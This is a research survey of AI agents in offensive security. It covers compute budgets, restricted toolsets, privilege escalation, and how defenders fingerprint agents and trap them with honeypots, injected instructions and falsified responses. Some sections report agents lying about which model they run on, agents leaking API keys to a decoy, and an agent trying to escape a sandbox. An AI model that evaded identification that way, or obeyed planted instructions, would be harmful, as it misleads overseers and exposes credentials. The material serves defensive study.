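McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, looked for the point where extra tokens stop helping. Their security data came from earlier AISI tests of ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

A model counted as "still improving" if, at the rate of the last doubling in tokens, a tenfold increase would raise its success rate by at least one percentage point. This is a weak test, because the last doubling had to add only 0.3 points. With five attempts at each of 71 tasks, two extra successes out of 355 were enough. The 8 per cent of tasks that required more than 10 million tokens are better evidence that large budgets matter.

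The results were more mixed on The Last Ones, AISI's older cyber range, where McFadyen and colleagues counted how many of 32 steps each model completed within 100 million tokens. Three of the five models were still improving at the limit, and the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score, probably because it couldn't do the later steps however many tokens it used, while Claude Mythos Preview had few steps left to complete.

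AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The newest models may need much less on shorter tasks. AISI reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its capture-the-flag suite with only 2.5 million tokens, though none of those tasks would take a person more than 12 hours.

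Extra tokens also seem to help most when the agent can check its work, for example by seeing whether it has captured a flag. On a benchmark of medical questions, which gives no such feedback, every model that McFadyen and colleagues tested stopped improving within 16,000 tokens.

### When a larger budget buys little

Business-logic flaws give the agent less to check. When Yang and colleagues raised the limits on ten unsolved AnonVul flaws, only 3 of 160 planned attempts succeeded after passing the original limits on time and money. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol spent an hour and $27.62 testing ideas about password resets, logged-in sessions and two-factor authentication without finding the flaw. In another, Kimi K2.6 guessed at old, published flaws for 159 turns and made up identifiers for some of them.

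These ten flaws were the hardest by the benchmark's standards, so they are a severe test of whether a larger budget helps. But they fit the pattern. An agent that has misunderstood who is allowed to do what can keep testing the wrong idea until its budget runs out.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes finding a sensible limit using the *expected cost per success*, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In one of Irregular's challenges, which combined lateral movement with exploiting a known flaw, a model succeeded in 4.16 per cent of runs. The average run cost $40.18, so each success cost about $965. Successful runs cost only $7.15 on average, because they stopped at the goal while the failures continued to the limit of 1,000 turns. A limit of $15 per run would have reduced the cost per success to at most $361, provided it kept all the successes.

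A limit can also be too low, cutting off runs that were about to succeed. AISI and Irregular found that the cost per success on difficult tasks first falls as the budget grows, then rises again. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a good limit for solving tasks cheaply, but measuring the most a model can do requires a larger one.

### Several attempts instead of one

An operator can also divide the available requests, time or tokens among several shorter attempts. If each of *k* independent attempts has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 3, this is 1 − 0.7^3, or about 66 per cent.

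Splitting a fixed token budget across several runs helps only if each run still gets enough tokens. McFadyen and colleagues compared splitting the budget with using it all in one run on several benchmarks, though not on security tasks. The most similar benchmark was TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks. A single run of 10 million tokens solved 66 per cent of the tasks, while ten runs of 1 million tokens solved 72 per cent between them. With a total budget below about 5 million tokens, the single run did better. Newer models generally gained less from splitting because they were better at recovering from mistakes within one run.

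The formula can be too optimistic even when the target is reset before each attempt, because it uses an average success rate for tasks that differ in difficulty. If Codex with GPT-5 had had the same 67 per cent chance on every XBOW task, its two passes together should have solved about 93 tasks, but they solved 81. The agent found some tasks easy both times and others too hard both times, so a second attempt mattered only for those in between.

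On a live target, the first attempt can also change the conditions of the second. Irregular points out that a failed attempt may alert the defenders, lead them to strengthen the system or close that route for good. Suppose that defenders notice a share *q* of failed attempts, and that once they notice one, they close the route. The agent then gets another attempt only if it fails unnoticed, which has probability *r* = (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). Its overall chance of success is *p*(1 + *r* + *r*² + … + *r*^(*k*−1)). With *p* = 0.3, this gives:

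| Attempts | No failures noticed | Half of failures noticed | Every failure noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 66% | 44% | 30% |
| 10 | 97% | 46% | 30% |

If defenders notice half of the failures, an agent with unlimited attempts still succeeds only 46 per cent of the time. Real defenders may miss the cause of an alert or take hours to act on it, in which case the agent does better. Lockouts can lower the agent's chances, because the first attempt may use up the password guesses that the second needs. If nobody noticed a failed attempt, an agent that kept notes from it may have a better chance the next time.

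The original formula better fits a criminal who attacks hundreds of companies, because a failure at one seldom warns the others. Irregular calculates that with a success rate of 1 per cent at $1 per attempt, such an attacker would spend an average of $100 per break-in. A penetration tester has only one target, but the formula still applies reasonably well if the owner has agreed not to respond and restores the system between attempts.

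### How limits distort test scores

A low token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. No model would have finished The Last Ones if the evaluation had stopped at 10 million tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens, so at least half of its successful runs would have failed under a limit of 50 million. Refusals can distort a score even more. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 9 per cent on Cybench because it refused 91 per cent of the attempts, and raising the limits would not have changed that.

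Comparisons are also unreliable when the systems have different limits. In PentestEval, Yang and colleagues let the PentestGPT adviser continue until its user ended the session, but limited PentestAgent to 10 commands for reconnaissance and 100 for exploitation. PentestGPT completed 31 per cent of attacks and PentestAgent completed 3 per cent. The different limits may explain some of that gap.

METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that evaluators can't report the score at which a model levels off if it never does. It suggests that they could instead choose a target score and report the budget needed to reach it. AISI prefers to publish the whole curve of success against budget.

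None of these methods corrects for the opposite error of overstating what an agent could do against a target that limits requests. Suppose an agent solves 90 per cent of a benchmark's tasks, but half of its successes take more than 300 requests. On a site that blocks visitors after 300 requests, the same runs would solve only 45 per cent of the tasks.

Researchers could estimate the effect of a limit without running new tests. Kassianik and colleagues calculated how DeepSeek v4 Flash would have scored with a limit of $0.80 by counting only the tasks it had solved for less in its existing runs. Its score fell from 86 to 76 per cent. The same method would work for requests if the harness had logged them. It would probably underestimate a good agent's score, though, because an agent told it has only 300 requests can choose them more carefully.

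## What can an agent do with a restricted shell or toolset?

An agent with plenty of requests, time and tokens may still lack the means to attack. It might have no command line of its own, or it might break into a server but get an account that can do almost nothing. In tests with the models of 2024 and 2025, agents often did better with a short list of reliable tools than with a full command line. Newer models can build some of the tools they lack, but they have a harder time making up for limited access to the target.

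### Few tools or weak access

"Limited shell access" can refer to two machines. The first is the agent's own computer. Some agents have a full command line there, often on Kali Linux, which comes with standard penetration-testing tools. Others can only call a few functions that the harness provides, such as one that sends a web request. The operator sets this restriction and can remove it.

The other machine is the target. Suppose an agent finds a flaw in the Fernhill Lamps website that lets it run commands on the web server. The agent gets only the rights of the account that runs the shop's software, which can't read other users' files or change the system. Each command may also run separately, with no continuing session, so the agent can't respond if a program stops to ask a question. And a firewall may block outgoing connections from the server, so the agent can't easily copy its tools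 there. These restrictions come from how the owner set up the server, and they apply however well equipped the agent's own computer is.

### Agents that can only send web requests

*VAST* tested agents with very few tools. The agents could send web requests and, in the main experiments, calculate the signatures some requests needed. They couldn't write scripts or run a scanner. The models were GLM-5.3, Grok 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

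This was enough for DeepSeek to solve 7 of the 9 tasks in which it could reach the flaw directly. The benchmark then put the same nine flaws behind a business workflow. The agent had to create two matching records, open a draft, amend it once and finalise it, and a mistake cancelled the draft. DeepSeek solved none of these tasks. GLM and Grok solved one each, even with 500 turns and no limit on requests. Their failed runs averaged 360 requests, and in every one the model stopped before it ran out of turns.

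Not knowing the workflow held the agents back more than lacking a command line. In a later experiment, the three models succeeded in 12 of 90 attempts at workflow tasks when given only the application's own description of its pages, and in 14 when also given a general hint. When the prompt explained the workflow in detail, they succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts, with the same two tools and fewer than half as many requests.

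A command line might have helped with one of the other tasks, which depended on a background program whose name the application didn't reveal. The models tried 67 different names across 18 attempts, and every attempt failed. When the application listed its installed programs, all 18 attempts succeeded within six turns. The harness allowed at most 160 requests (four tool calls per turn for 40 turns), whereas a script could have tried thousands of names. But *VAST* didn't test any agents with a command line, so it can't show whether a script would have found the right one.

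A test limited to web requests mainly measures how well a model can work out an application's rules from its responses. A test with a full command line, like the Codex tests on the XBOW benchmark, also measures how well the model writes scripts and uses security tools, and it lets the agent replace some reasoning with automated guessing. The two tests should give similar results for a flaw like the one in Fernhill's order pages, but a test without scripts would probably make an agent look much weaker at blind SQL injection than it is. Comparing *VAST*'s scores with Codex's wouldn't show how much the command line helps, because the tasks and models also differ.

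### Incalmo's five tasks

Giving an agent a wider range of operations can make it perform worse. Incalmo, a research system that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, worked by taking the command line away from the model. Nie and colleagues write that the range of operations available to an agent largely determines which security tasks it can address, which is true when the agent lacks something essential.

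*Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas et al., 2025) gives the model five tasks to choose from: scan a network, move to another host, gain higher privileges, search a host for information, and extract data. The model writes a short program that states which tasks to perform on which hosts. Software with no language model in it then selects a suitable tool or exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) and runs it. Incalmo also keeps a database of the hosts and credentials it has found, works out possible routes through the network, and maintains a connection to each host it controls. The model can query the database and the route finder instead of holding everything in its context.

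The networks had 22 to 50 hosts and no defenders. In the main comparison, Incalmo and the strongest baseline both used Claude Sonnet 4, with five attempts of up to 75 minutes on each network. The baseline gave Sonnet 4 an ordinary command line and a prompt written with an expert's help.

| Result over five attempts | Incalmo | Command line |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at least one target | 37 of 40 networks | 3 of 40 |
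| Reached a target in every attempt | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Reached every target | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

The figure of 37 is lenient, since reaching one database in one of the five attempts was enough to count. But Incalmo leads just as clearly on the stricter measures.

Singer and colleagues read the logs from ten of the networks to see what went wrong when the agent used the command line. Depending on the model and the network, 47 to 90 per cent of the agent's commands had nothing to do with a successful attack. The agent also carried out 6 to 41 per cent of the relevant tasks incorrectly. *From Capabilities to Performance* reports a similar problem in agents of the GPT-4 era, which repeated malformed commands even after corrective feedback. When Sonnet 4 broke into a host, it often sent each later command through the original exploit instead of setting up a stable connection. This became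 unreliable once the attack involved several hosts.

These failures suggest that the models could plan an attack but not carry it out. The choice of model made fairly little difference once Incalmo handled the execution. Ten models, including small ones such as Claude Haiku 3.5 and GPT-4o mini, each reached a target in six to nine of ten networks. In a simulation of the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax, Haiku 3.5 with Incalmo extracted every database, while the larger Sonnet 4 with a command line extracted a single file.

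The models apparently also struggled to combine small steps into a finished task, even when each step was sure to be well formed. Singer and colleagues replaced the five tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file or using a particular exploit. Incalmo used much the same actions to carry out its five tasks, and the models could still query the database and the route finder, but none of the ten models reached a target in any of the ten networks.

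In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 executed tasks itself. It failed in all three networks tested when it carried out all five kinds of task. When it carried out only one kind and ordinary software did the rest, it succeeded in all three networks with some kinds of task but not with others. This is consistent with errors compounding over a long attack.

Incalmo's planning also had weaknesses. In the three networks where it failed, the model needed to scan from both outside and inside, but it didn't seem to allow for the two scans giving different results. In other networks, it sometimes stopped after reaching one target, although the route finder could have shown it more.

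The comparison probably overstates how well Incalmo would do elsewhere. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges that some of the tools were built with these scenarios in mind. Incalmo can exploit only flaws that its library covers, so it would be less useful on an unfamiliar network. The models tested are also old. OpenAI's safeguards kept GPT-5 out of the tests, and the strongest model tested was probably Sonnet 4.

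A short list of tasks also makes it easier for a penetration tester to check an agent's actions against the rules of engagement. Ordinary code can easily check a request to move to a named host, but a long command is much harder to check when its effects depend on a script the model has just written.

### Counting only control of the target

Capturing a flag doesn't always show that an agent controls a machine, because the agent may have needed to read only one file. In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attack as successful only when the agent obtained a shell on the target. Each host in their benchmark, TermiBench, ran one program with a publicly known flaw and up to seven other programs with no planted flaw. The agent received only the range of network addresses to attack.

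Mai and colleagues tested their own agent, TermiAgent, and automated versions of two older agents on 230 of these hosts and on the 33 tasks of Auto-Pen-Bench, an older flag-based benchmark. Each agent had five attempts at each target and needed to succeed only once.

| Agent | Model | Flags | Shells | Shells with root access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | DeepSeek-V3 | 4 of 33 (12%) | 0 of 230 | 0 |
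| VulnBot | DeepSeek-V3 | 9 of 33 (27%) | 15 of 230 (7%) | 9 |
| TermiAgent | DeepSeek-V3 | 15 of 33 (45%) | 128 of 230 (56%) | 46 |
| TermiAgent | GPT-5 | 11 of 33 (33%) | 91 of 230 (40%) | 52 |

The older agents did much better at capturing flags than at obtaining shells. Most of this gap may be due to the hints that came with the flag tasks, such as where to start, and rather little to the stricter definition of success. When Mai and colleagues removed the hints, VulnBot's score fell from 9 flags to 3, which is 9 per cent of the tasks and close to the 7 per cent of hosts on which it obtained a shell. However, the numbers are small, and the two benchmarks have different targets.

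TermiAgent scored higher on shells than on flags. It has a library of more than 2,400 ready-made exploits for known flaws, and every TermiBench host had a known flaw. Its memory selects only the information relevant to the current line of attack. Mai and colleagues tested the value of both features with Qwen3-30B, an open model that obtained 118 shells with the full agent. It obtained 83 without the exploits collected from public code repositories and 39 without the selective memory, so the memory mattered more than those exploits.

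As with Incalmo, good tools made the size of the model less important. A version of Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters obtained 137 shells, more than GPT-5 did. (Mai and colleagues write that TermiAgent took over more than half of the hosts with every model, but with GPT-5 it took over 40 per cent.)

A restrictive harness can make a stronger model do worse than a weaker one. VulnBot obtained 15 shells with DeepSeek-V3 but only 3 with GPT-5. GPT-5 wrote longer commands that combined several operations, and VulnBot's software couldn't handle them.

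Control of a host is a more meaningful result for a network's owner than a captured flag, but a shell may give the agent very little power. With DeepSeek-V3, only 46 of TermiAgent's 128 shells had root access. Mai and colleagues recorded which shells had root access but didn't test whether agents could gain it from an ordinary account.

### From a limited account to root

*Enhancing Linux Privilege Escalation Attack Capabilities of Local LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which an agent logs in to a Linux host with an ordinary account, as an attacker with a stolen password might, and has to gain root access. The test uses 12 virtual machines, each with one planted weakness, such as a reused password, a secret left in a configuration file, or a scheduled job with too many rights.

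Even a small model can learn to exploit common configuration mistakes, so owners shouldn't assume that doing so takes an expensive one. The leading security agents mostly run in a provider's cloud, which limits their use with sensitive data. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) describes a local alternative, a model with 4 billion parameters that fits on a single consumer graphics card. The model had 20 rounds to gain root access in each of 12 scenarios that were kept out of its training. Training on worked examples from automatically generated practice machines nearly doubled its success rate. Reinforcement learning, in which the model practises and an automatic check rewards success, then raised the rate to 93 per cent, higher than that of any other model tested that fits on one such card.

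One *VAST* task combined weak access with a lack of tools. The agent had no login on the Linux host and could only send web requests to a program that ran there under an ordinary account. That account was allowed to run one system tool as root. In 16 of 18 attempts, the agents used this permission to read a file that only root could open.

These tests are still much easier than gaining root access on a well-maintained host. Each machine has a planted weakness, usually of a familiar kind, and nobody is monitoring it. If the owner has removed the configuration mistakes, the agent may have to write an exploit for a flaw in hardened software. *ExploitBench* (2026) tested this skill on 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It divides exploitation into 16 milestones, from reaching the flawed code to running any code the attacker likes. Eight publicly available models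 routinely crashed the engine but did not routinely get it to run their own code. A private model was able to run its own code within 300 turns. The benchmark dates from May 2026, so the best public models may well have improved since. Results on a browser engine are also only a rough guide to how models would do against an operating system.

### Do newer models make the missing tools?

If models can write missing tools or repair broken ones, the toolset an operator supplies should matter less with each model generation. The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which compared two of its models on the Equifax simulation. With only a standard command line on Kali Linux, Claude Sonnet 3.5 searched its own machine, judged the environment too restricted and stopped without scanning the target network. When given Incalmo, Sonnet 3.5 extracted data from all 48 databases. The newer Claude Sonnet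 4.5 succeeded without Incalmo in 2 of 5 attempts. It recognised a flaw that had been public since 2017 and wrote a working exploit from memory.

Schneier (2026), in *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities*, quotes this result and predicts that automatic exploitation "will be a major change in cybersecurity". The result shows progress, but it is weaker evidence about how agents perform without specialized tools than it first appears. Sonnet 4.5 made no meaningful progress without the toolkit on 5 of the 9 networks Anthropic tested. Sonnet 4 had already extracted one file from an Equifax simulation with a command line in Singer and colleagues' tests, so the latest step was smaller than the comparison with Sonnet 3.5 suggests. Reproducing a famous exploit from memory also takes less skill than building a tool for an unfamiliar system.

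The Astra models' results on Zero Energy are stronger evidence, because the models built and repaired their own tools without internet access. But the AI Security Institute didn't publish a comparison with agents that had a ready-made toolkit, so it isn't clear how much a toolkit would still have helped. The best test would run several generations of models on the same networks, with and without a toolkit, to see whether the toolkit's advantage shrinks in newer models. No public test of this kind seems to include the newest models.

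A model also needs somewhere to run the tools it writes. An agent with a bare command line can write and run its own scanner, but an agent that can only send web requests can't, however capable the model is. The operator's choice of tools will therefore continue to matter for agents restricted in this way.

A new tool can't give the agent rights that its account lacks, but a better model may find more ways to use the access it has. In one successful run, Sonnet 4.5 had no continuing session on the web server and no direct connection to the databases. It sent commands one at a time through the flaw in the website, found login keys on the server, and used them to reach the databases from there. Anthropic's record of the run lists "2+ database files", compared with the 48 that Sonnet 3.5 extracted with Incalmo's stable connections.

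## Can defenders recognise an agent by its traffic and behaviour?

Defenders can often work out which model and harness are behind an attack, but mostly when the agent has connected to a decoy built for that purpose. Picking an attack out of ordinary traffic is much harder, because people and harmless agents do many of the same things. Decoys can also mislead agents. In one experiment, decoys protected every real target, but in another, about four in five attacks still succeeded.

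### What an agent leaves behind

A web server logs an agent's requests, and a host may log its commands. The defender can't see the model, its context or its reasoning, and has to infer everything from these records.

Timing is one of the more useful clues. An agent that calls its model before each action pauses for a few seconds while the model generates text, whereas a script can send hundreds of requests without a break. Many agents both call the model and run scripts in one session, so the log shows bursts of requests with gaps between them. The order of actions can also help, since agents often respond to a failure by trying several other tools in quick succession.

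Tools also leave signatures. Browsers and command-line programs usually put a name and version in every request, and they differ slightly in how they set up an encrypted connection. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) describes a system that records such differences in the encrypted connection, the web request, and the agent's actions on the page. Most of these signatures are default settings, so a missing one proves very little.

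An agent also reads text that a person would rarely look at, such as comments in a page's code. A defender can put text there and see whether the visitor reacts to it.

A defender who recognises a visitor as an agent still has to decide whether it is attacking, because agents without bad intent can also look like intruders. In July 2026, Sophos, a security company, reported that coding agents were setting off old rules in its endpoint software. It had written one of these rules more than five years earlier to catch disguised commands in PowerShell, a Windows command language, but the rule now fired on similarly formatted commands from coding agents. The agents also tend to try one technique after another, much as a human intruder does.

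### Naming the model and the harness

Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tested whether a website can tell which model is behind a browsing agent. They gave 14 models ordinary research and shopping tasks in the same harness, and recorded each click, scroll and keystroke with its time. Their classifier, trained on these records, had F1 scores ranging from 45 per cent for the hardest model to identify to 96 per cent for the easiest. (F1 combines the share of a model's sessions that the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model.) Guessing would score about 7 per cent. None of the agents was attacking anything, so the study doesn't show that a website could recognise an attack.

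In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) identified the models behind attacking agents using four fake services that seem to hold valuable credentials. Most of the services release the credentials only after the agent completes routine-looking paperwork. Three of the four require the agent to state which model it runs on, and two of those also require short pieces of writing, such as a log entry or a plan for undoing a change. The researchers compare the writing with samples from known models, because models differ in wording and layout even when they write the same kind of document.

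One study tested a method for identifying the model behind an agent, using 15 models and seven kinds of attack. On the two services that collected both the agents' stated model names and samples of their writing, the method identified the right model in 91 and 92 per cent of runs. The stated name alone was enough in 88 and 90 per cent of runs. The writing alone was enough in 45 and 54 per cent, which is well above chance, but most of the accuracy comes from agents giving their model's name.

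Agents often gave false names too, usually those of old models. One agent running Grok 4.6 tried to connect 123 times under 69 different names, and gave the right one once. Pasquini and colleagues therefore take the first well-formed name that isn't on a list of common false ones. This rule was right in 89 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent for taking whichever name came first.

The method is much weaker when the attacker has told the agent to lie about which model it is. In a test with six models, agents gave their assigned false name in 92 per cent of runs, and the combined method's accuracy fell to 8 per cent. Writing alone still identified the right model in 77 per cent of runs. Trusting a stated name only when the database holds samples from that model raised the combined accuracy back to 79 per cent. This is encouraging, but the test used one service and one kind of attack,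 and all the false names belonged to models outside the database. Across all 15 models, writing alone had been right only about half the time on the same service.

Harnesses leave their own traces because they differ in how long they let a command run, whether they run several tool calls at once, and how they hide passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it. The fourth fake service records the effects of these differences and identified the right harness in 92 per cent of runs, though there were only four to choose from.

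Knowing the model and harness can help a defender link separate attacks and test defences against the software attackers use, but it doesn't identify the attacker. But all of this evidence comes from agents that had already connected to a decoy, so the defender had good reason to be suspicious before any classifier ran.

### Text written for the model to read

Some earlier decoys relied on *prompt injection*, text that gives instructions to any model that reads it. Pasquini and colleagues compared this approach with their own on five models. Agents gave the correct model name in 14 of 15 runs when the service required it to connect, but in none of 30 runs when the service contained an injected instruction to report it.

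The instruction also revealed the decoy to some agents. After excluding runs in which an agent had seen the word "trap" in a machine name, the researchers had 21 runs with an injected instruction. The agent recognised the injection during the attack in all 21, and went on to call the service a decoy in 12. The researchers used a published injection word for word, so a new one might work better. But defenders probably shouldn't rely on current models to obey instructions planted in a target.

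### Malicious tasks that resemble ordinary ones

In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested whether network traffic alone can show that an agent is doing something malicious. They recorded 3,114 runs across 20 tasks, from answering questions to attacking a practice web application, and trained 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on part of the data. Because the contents were encrypted, the methods had to use features such as packet size, direction and timing.

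All 13 methods were more than 90 per cent accurate, but that figure is nearly meaningless because the test set had 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones. A method that called every run harmless would have scored 90.4 per cent. Seven of the 13 caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, and the weakest caught 3. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 and wrongly flagged 2 of the harmless runs.

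Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on the web application but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code or tried to escape a restricted environment. Scanning and attacking a website produces unusual traffic, but the traffic from writing malicious code looks much like that from writing any other code, because the difference is in the encrypted contents.

These results are fairly encouraging for detecting penetration-testing agents, but the researchers recorded the traffic on the agent's side, including its calls to the model. The owner of a website under attack would see only the requests that reach the site, so the results apply better to a company checking on agents running inside its own network. Li and colleagues also used the same tasks for training and testing, so an unfamiliar kind of attack might be harder to catch.

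### Alerts in AISI's own cloud

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, a case study from July 2026, shows how commercial products responded to agents in a real working environment. Over two weeks, the institute's staff used several frontier models to look for weaknesses in a staging copy of its research platform, which runs on Amazon's cloud. The autonomous agents started with an ordinary researcher's access. One model found a five-step attack that gave it access to other users' data, for less than £150 in tokens.

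The copy had the same detection systems as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agents' activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment and runs a small sensor on each host, flagged some of the more aggressive behaviour, including unexpected network traffic and repeated attempts to assume credentials.

AISI doesn't report what share of the activity the advanced system flagged, or whether it flagged the five-step attack, so the system may have caught only the most conspicuous actions. An agent that uses an ordinary account for permitted actions produces little that a detector could flag, even if the result is a serious breach. The exercise also involved only one environment and two unnamed products, and it measured alerts, not the automatic containment that some EDR products add.

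### One real attack in a hundred alerts

A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose Fernhill Lamps gets 10,000 sessions a day and one of them is an attack. Its detector catches 95 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 1 per cent of legitimate sessions. On an average day it raises 0.95 correct alerts and about 100 false ones, so about 1 alert in 100 is right. If each alert takes ten minutes to check, checking them all takes almost 17 hours a day.

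Catching more attacks barely helps, because even if the detector caught every attack, only 1 in 101 alerts would be correct. To make half of the alerts correct, the shop would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500.

Deep Fingerprinting's results in the ANT test, 85 per cent caught and 1.1 per cent wrongly flagged, are close to these invented figures. At Fernhill's attack rate, about 1 in 125 of its alerts would be correct. Five other methods flagged none of the 189 harmless runs, but a method that wrongly flags 1.6 per cent of harmless runs on average would have a 5 per cent chance of doing the same. A test would need tens of thousands of harmless sessions to show that a detector is good enough for a busy website.

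A second check can help a great deal. If Fernhill passed each flagged session to another detector with the same error rates, and the two made independent mistakes, 47 per cent of the remaining alerts would be correct. But two detectors will often make the same mistakes. For example, a customer's shopping agent that works quickly and retries failed pages could easily set off both.

The shop can also watch places where legitimate visitors rarely go. If 1 session in 100 on an administration page is an attack, about half of the original detector's alerts will be correct. It can go further with a decoy server that does nothing for the business. No customer has a reason to log in to it, so almost any attempt deserves attention. Some false alarms will remain, for example from a search engine's crawler or a curious employee.

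### Decoys that adapt to the agent

A *honeypot* is a decoy system that attracts attackers so that defenders can watch them or waste their time. *AgentSnare* tested several kinds of honeypot on 15 web applications with publicly known flaws. The attacker, a version of PentestGPT run with four different models, had three attempts at each application and up to 200 tool calls per attempt. The real flaws remained exploitable throughout.

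AgentSnare's own decoy is an imitation server that a small language model extends as the agent explores it. If the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, the model writes one that fits what the agent has already seen. Ordinary software then keeps a record of the file, so the agent finds the same contents if it looks again. The table shows how many of the 15 applications each attacker broke into:

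| Attacker's model | No decoys | Fixed decoys | Cowrie | HoneyLLMd | AgentSnare | Tool calls spent on AgentSnare's decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 47% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 38% |
| MiniMax M3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 56% |
| GLM-5.3 | 11 | 11 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 59% |

The 13 fixed decoys, which included misleading files and injected instructions, protected nothing. The agents ignored those that didn't fit their current theory and dropped others after one or two checks. Cowrie, a widely used honeypot that imitates a command line, did somewhat better, as did HoneyLLMd, which uses a language model to write its responses.

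AgentSnare also led agents to report false successes. Agents reported finishing the task 724 times, and 648 of those reports relied on evidence from the decoy. These false reports probably protected the real applications as much as the lost time did, because an agent has less reason to keep looking once it has reported success.

The zeros are impressive, but they cover fewer real tests than the 60 combinations of model and application suggest. Without decoys, the attackers broke into only 29 of the 60, and two models accounted for 24 of those successes. An agent allowed more than 200 tool calls might also leave the decoy and reach the real flaw.

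In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) reported much weaker results. They placed an adaptive decoy beside a web address with a real SQL injection flaw and ran eight agents with two models each. The agents captured the flag in 46 of 48 runs without the decoy (95.8 per cent) and 38 of 48 with it (79.2 per cent). Five of the eight lost successes came from two agents, CAI and PentestAgent, running on DeepSeek V4 Flash. With three runs for each combination of agent and model, a difference of one or two successes could easily be chance.

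The decoy was also designed to make each agent reveal the key it uses to access its model. Agents did so in 9 of 48 runs, all with CAI or PentestAgent. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 identified the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. Strix, another agent, couldn't have complied because it runs its tools in an isolated environment with no access to the key. That is a sensible precaution for any penetration tester, since a real target could contain a similar trap.

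The difference between the two experiments may be mostly due to the targets. AgentTrap's attackers almost always succeeded when there was no decoy, so the flaw was evidently easy. An agent that finds a flaw quickly has little time to be distracted. AgentSnare's applications were harder, which gave its decoy more time to work. AgentTrap's attackers also included newer Claude models.

Decoys in a network can cost an attacker money even if they don't hide the real hosts. In *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots*, Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) put eight decoys among 20 hosts and used an agent based on o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025. An agent that entered a decoy and had no rule for leaving spent about 50 cents in model fees there, a tenth of the largest budget in the study. But screening software recognised four of the decoys before the agent entered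 them, without rejecting any real host. A further check after entry cut the average loss to 4 cents, although this result depended on how the decoys were configured. Most of the decoys were standard open-source products, so one installed unchanged may not fool every agent.

### False evidence about real flaws

A defender can also falsify the real application's responses. In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) put software between the agent and a practice online shop. The shop carried out each request normally, but the software changed some responses before they reached the agent. An agent could therefore exploit a flaw and still receive a message that the attempt had failed.

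The researchers compared 225 runs with false evidence with 225 matching runs without it. They used GPT-5.5 and four Chinese models (Qwen3.7 Max, Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), all running in Claude Code. A finding counted as verified only if the agent obtained real proof and wrote a report that the proof supported.

| Flaw | False evidence | When it appeared | Verified with true responses | Verified with false responses |
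|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | A failed login or an empty search | Every time | 44% | 0% |
| Access to another customer's basket | An empty basket that seems to be the agent's own | First two times | 45% | 40% |
| Password data in a login token | A token without that data | Once | 84% | 59% |

None of the five models verified the SQL injection flaw when the evidence was false. The agents took a median of 14 extra actions, nine of them repeats. In 19 of 75 runs they tried a different approach, but none of these attempts worked, although the researchers had left a way to get a true response. Doubling the time limit in a smaller test made no difference.

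The software falsified evidence of SQL injection every time, and the other evidence only once or twice. Repetition may therefore explain most of the difference, so the results don't show that SQL injection is the easiest flaw to hide. Agents that later received a true response usually used it well. In the login token task, they found real proof in 45 of 75 runs and reported it properly in 44.

This method is limited as a defence because the application still carries out the attack. If the agent's request deletes a customer's order, the order is gone even if the agent thinks the request failed. An owner who leaves the method on during an authorised penetration test may also get a report that omits serious flaws, because the false evidence can mislead the tester.

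### Do signatures last?

A common objection to all these methods is that models and harnesses change every few months, so a signature may soon be out of date. The evidence partly supports this. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on one harness and tested it on another, accuracy fell almost to chance. Training on both harnesses brought the average F1 score back to between 74 and 81 per cent. Changing the agents' timing also made the original classifier much less accurate, but retraining on the changed records largely restored its accuracy.

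Retraining requires examples of the new agent, which a defender may not know exists. The classifier was only modestly better than chance at recognising sessions from models it hadn't been trained on. Seed 2.0 Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it hadn't, the classifier did worse than chance at recognising the model as unknown in three of the four sets of tasks.

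Writing style seems to depend less on the harness. When Pasquini and colleagues left one harness out of the training data, identification from writing alone fell by at most 4 percentage points. Leaving out one kind of attack lowered it by up to 9. They can add a new model to their database with a few samples and no retraining. In a small public deployment of their decoys, they also identified an attacker as DeepSeek V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, although their tests had included neither the model nor the harness.

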